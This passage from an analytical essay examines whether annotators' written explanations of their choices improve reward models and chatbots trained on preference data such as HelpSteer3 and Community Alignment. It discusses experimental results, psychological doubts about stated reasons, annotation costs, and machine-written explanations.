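| The same method, rerun by Li and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| The same method, rerun by Li and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Checklists, Qwen3 4B | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Checklists, Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 70.3% |

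Wang, Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for their method, but their seven individual results average 63.4%, so the gain is just under 2 points instead of more than 3. The method improved results on all seven benchmarks, but the gain almost disappeared when Li and colleagues reran it on other models. The rerun may be a little unfair to the method, because researchers have less reason to get the best out of a rival's method than out of their own.

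The gain of about 3 points from checklists is larger, but it doesn't come from the human explanations alone. When Li and colleagues stopped training the checklist writer after it had learned from the explanations, the average for Gemma fell to 66.7%, below the result for choices alone. The checklists became useful only after further training on which critiques had led to the right choice. But performance rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of human explanations from zero to 12,000, so they did contribute something.

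Both experiments suggest a problem for anyone who wants to train on Community Alignment, where more than half of the comparisons have no explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding good reasons only for the pairs with human explanations was worse than ignoring the explanations. When Li and colleagues tested this method, Gemma averaged 67.4%, no better than with choices alone. Both teams got better results by training a model to judge critiques for the remaining pairs too.

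The better reward models also produced better chatbots. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one chatbot with their reward model and another with a reward model trained on choices alone. Four language models compared the answers and chose the first chatbot's 52% of the time and the second's 39%; the rest were ties. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot trained with the checklist method followed all the instructions in 87.1% of test prompts, compared with 83.7% for one trained on choices alone.

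These results are encouraging for judgments of quality. HelpSteer3's annotators followed a shared guideline, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered out strong disagreement, so it makes sense to treat a human explanation as the correct reason for a choice. In a dataset about values, ten people may each have a different good reason, and a bonus for matching one person's reason would penalise the other nine. Neither experiment used Community Alignment's explanations or tested whether explanations help a model learn what different people want.

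### Do people know why they chose?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised the best-known doubt about stated reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

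Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead give a cause that seems plausible. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

An annotator might pick an answer because it came first or had a neat list, then mistakenly write that they chose it because it was respectful and balanced. A developer who trained a model on that explanation would teach it what people consider a respectable reason.

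But the stockings were an extreme case, because shoppers had no difference to report. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can explain a choice correctly when its cause is noticeable and plausible. If one reply to the grieving user mentions God and the other doesn't, a devout annotator who gives this as the reason is probably right. Explanations are likely to be less reliable when the answers are nearly identical, which is another reason to vary the candidate answers.

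An explanation can also be valuable even if it doesn't describe what caused the choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examined a sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had chosen the reply with the most errors. These users presumably didn't notice the errors and would have chosen differently if they had. If they had said they wanted accuracy, their explanations would have been a better guide to their wishes than their choices were.

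Developers could test annotators' stated reasons by using them to predict new choices. If an annotator says they preferred a secular reply because it was short, the developer can show them a short religious reply and a long secular one. If the annotator picks the long one, brevity was probably not the main reason. The important comparison is with the reason an outsider would guess after reading the same replies and seeing which one the annotator chose. If the annotator's explanation predicts their later choices no better than the outsider's guess does, it adds little.

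Position effects are even easier to check. Developers can put the answers in random order and count how often people choose the first one. If they choose it 35% of the time when there are four answers, position affects at least some of the choices, even if the explanations sound good.

Having to give a reason might also change the choice. An annotator who knows that an auditor will read their explanation may pick the answer that is easiest to defend. Participants in the CoVal study ranked the answers to each prompt before they saw the criteria, so the criteria for a prompt could not influence its ranking. However, they may have kept those criteria in mind for the next prompt. Developers could measure such effects by asking a random half of the annotators for explanations and comparing the two halves' choices on the same prompts.

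### Who writes, and at what cost

People differ in how well they write and how much they enjoy it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that participants varied in how well they could say what they wanted and how much effort they put in. An annotator who writes three precise sentences gives a model more to learn from than one who writes "it's nicer", even if both care equally.

This matters more because good writers may want different things from everyone else. In their PRISM instructions, people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. The researchers looked for such patterns without a prior hypothesis, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if graduates also write longer and clearer explanations, a model trained on those explanations may learn to favor truthfulness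 over politeness more than the population does.

Ready-made criteria are a partial answer, because rating a sentence is easier than writing one. But people may rate the criteria they are given without thinking of what is missing. It would help if developers collected criteria from some participants and had others rate them, because support would then depend on how many people agree with an idea rather than how well it is written. In the exploratory study that preceded Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used a platform that works this way, with participants voting on one another's written responses. Annotators could also speak their reasons in their own language and have software transcribe them.

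Writing also takes time. If each of Community Alignment's 103,000 explanations took a minute, the total would be about 1,700 hours, which would cost between $48,000 and $154,000 at $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators could have spent this time making more comparisons, but a 68th comparison from the same person adds very little to an estimate of the population's average, so an explanation for one of the first 67 may well be worth more. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that explanations for a fifth of the comparisons can be enough. Choosing that fifth at random would avoid overrepresenting people who like to explain themselves.

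### Explanations written by models

Just and colleagues found that machine-written explanations help in training, so whether developers should pay people to write explanations depends on their purpose. A model can often describe the difference between two answers well, and this may be all that a general reward model needs. But an explanation that a model derives from a choice adds no information about the person who made it. If a model is given the grieving user's message, the two replies and the fact that someone chose the secular one, it has the same information about the atheist as about the devout annotator, so it can't match each reason to the right person.

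For the same reason, annotators who secretly use a chatbot do more damage to a dataset about values than to one about quality. If an annotator pastes in the four answers and asks for a reason to prefer the third, the chatbot may well describe that answer's strengths accurately. An auditor would grade the explanation highly, but it would give the chatbot's prediction of a likely reason instead of the annotator's own.

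Researchers could use Community Alignment to test most of these doubts, because many of its annotators made dozens of choices and explained some of them. They could train four versions of a model to predict each person's later choices. The first would learn only from the person's earlier choices. The other three would also learn from explanations of those choices, written respectively by the person, by a language model, and by other annotators who had picked the same answer to the same prompt. If people's own explanations gave the best predictions, they would contain information about individuals. If the machine-written ones did just as well, developers could stop paying for human explanations, at least for this purpose.

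Writing explanations takes time, so the version that learns only from choices should get as many extra choices as annotators could have made in that time. Researchers should also report results separately by education and language. If explanations improved predictions for graduates but not for people who left school early, adding them would make the model more accurate on average but less representative.
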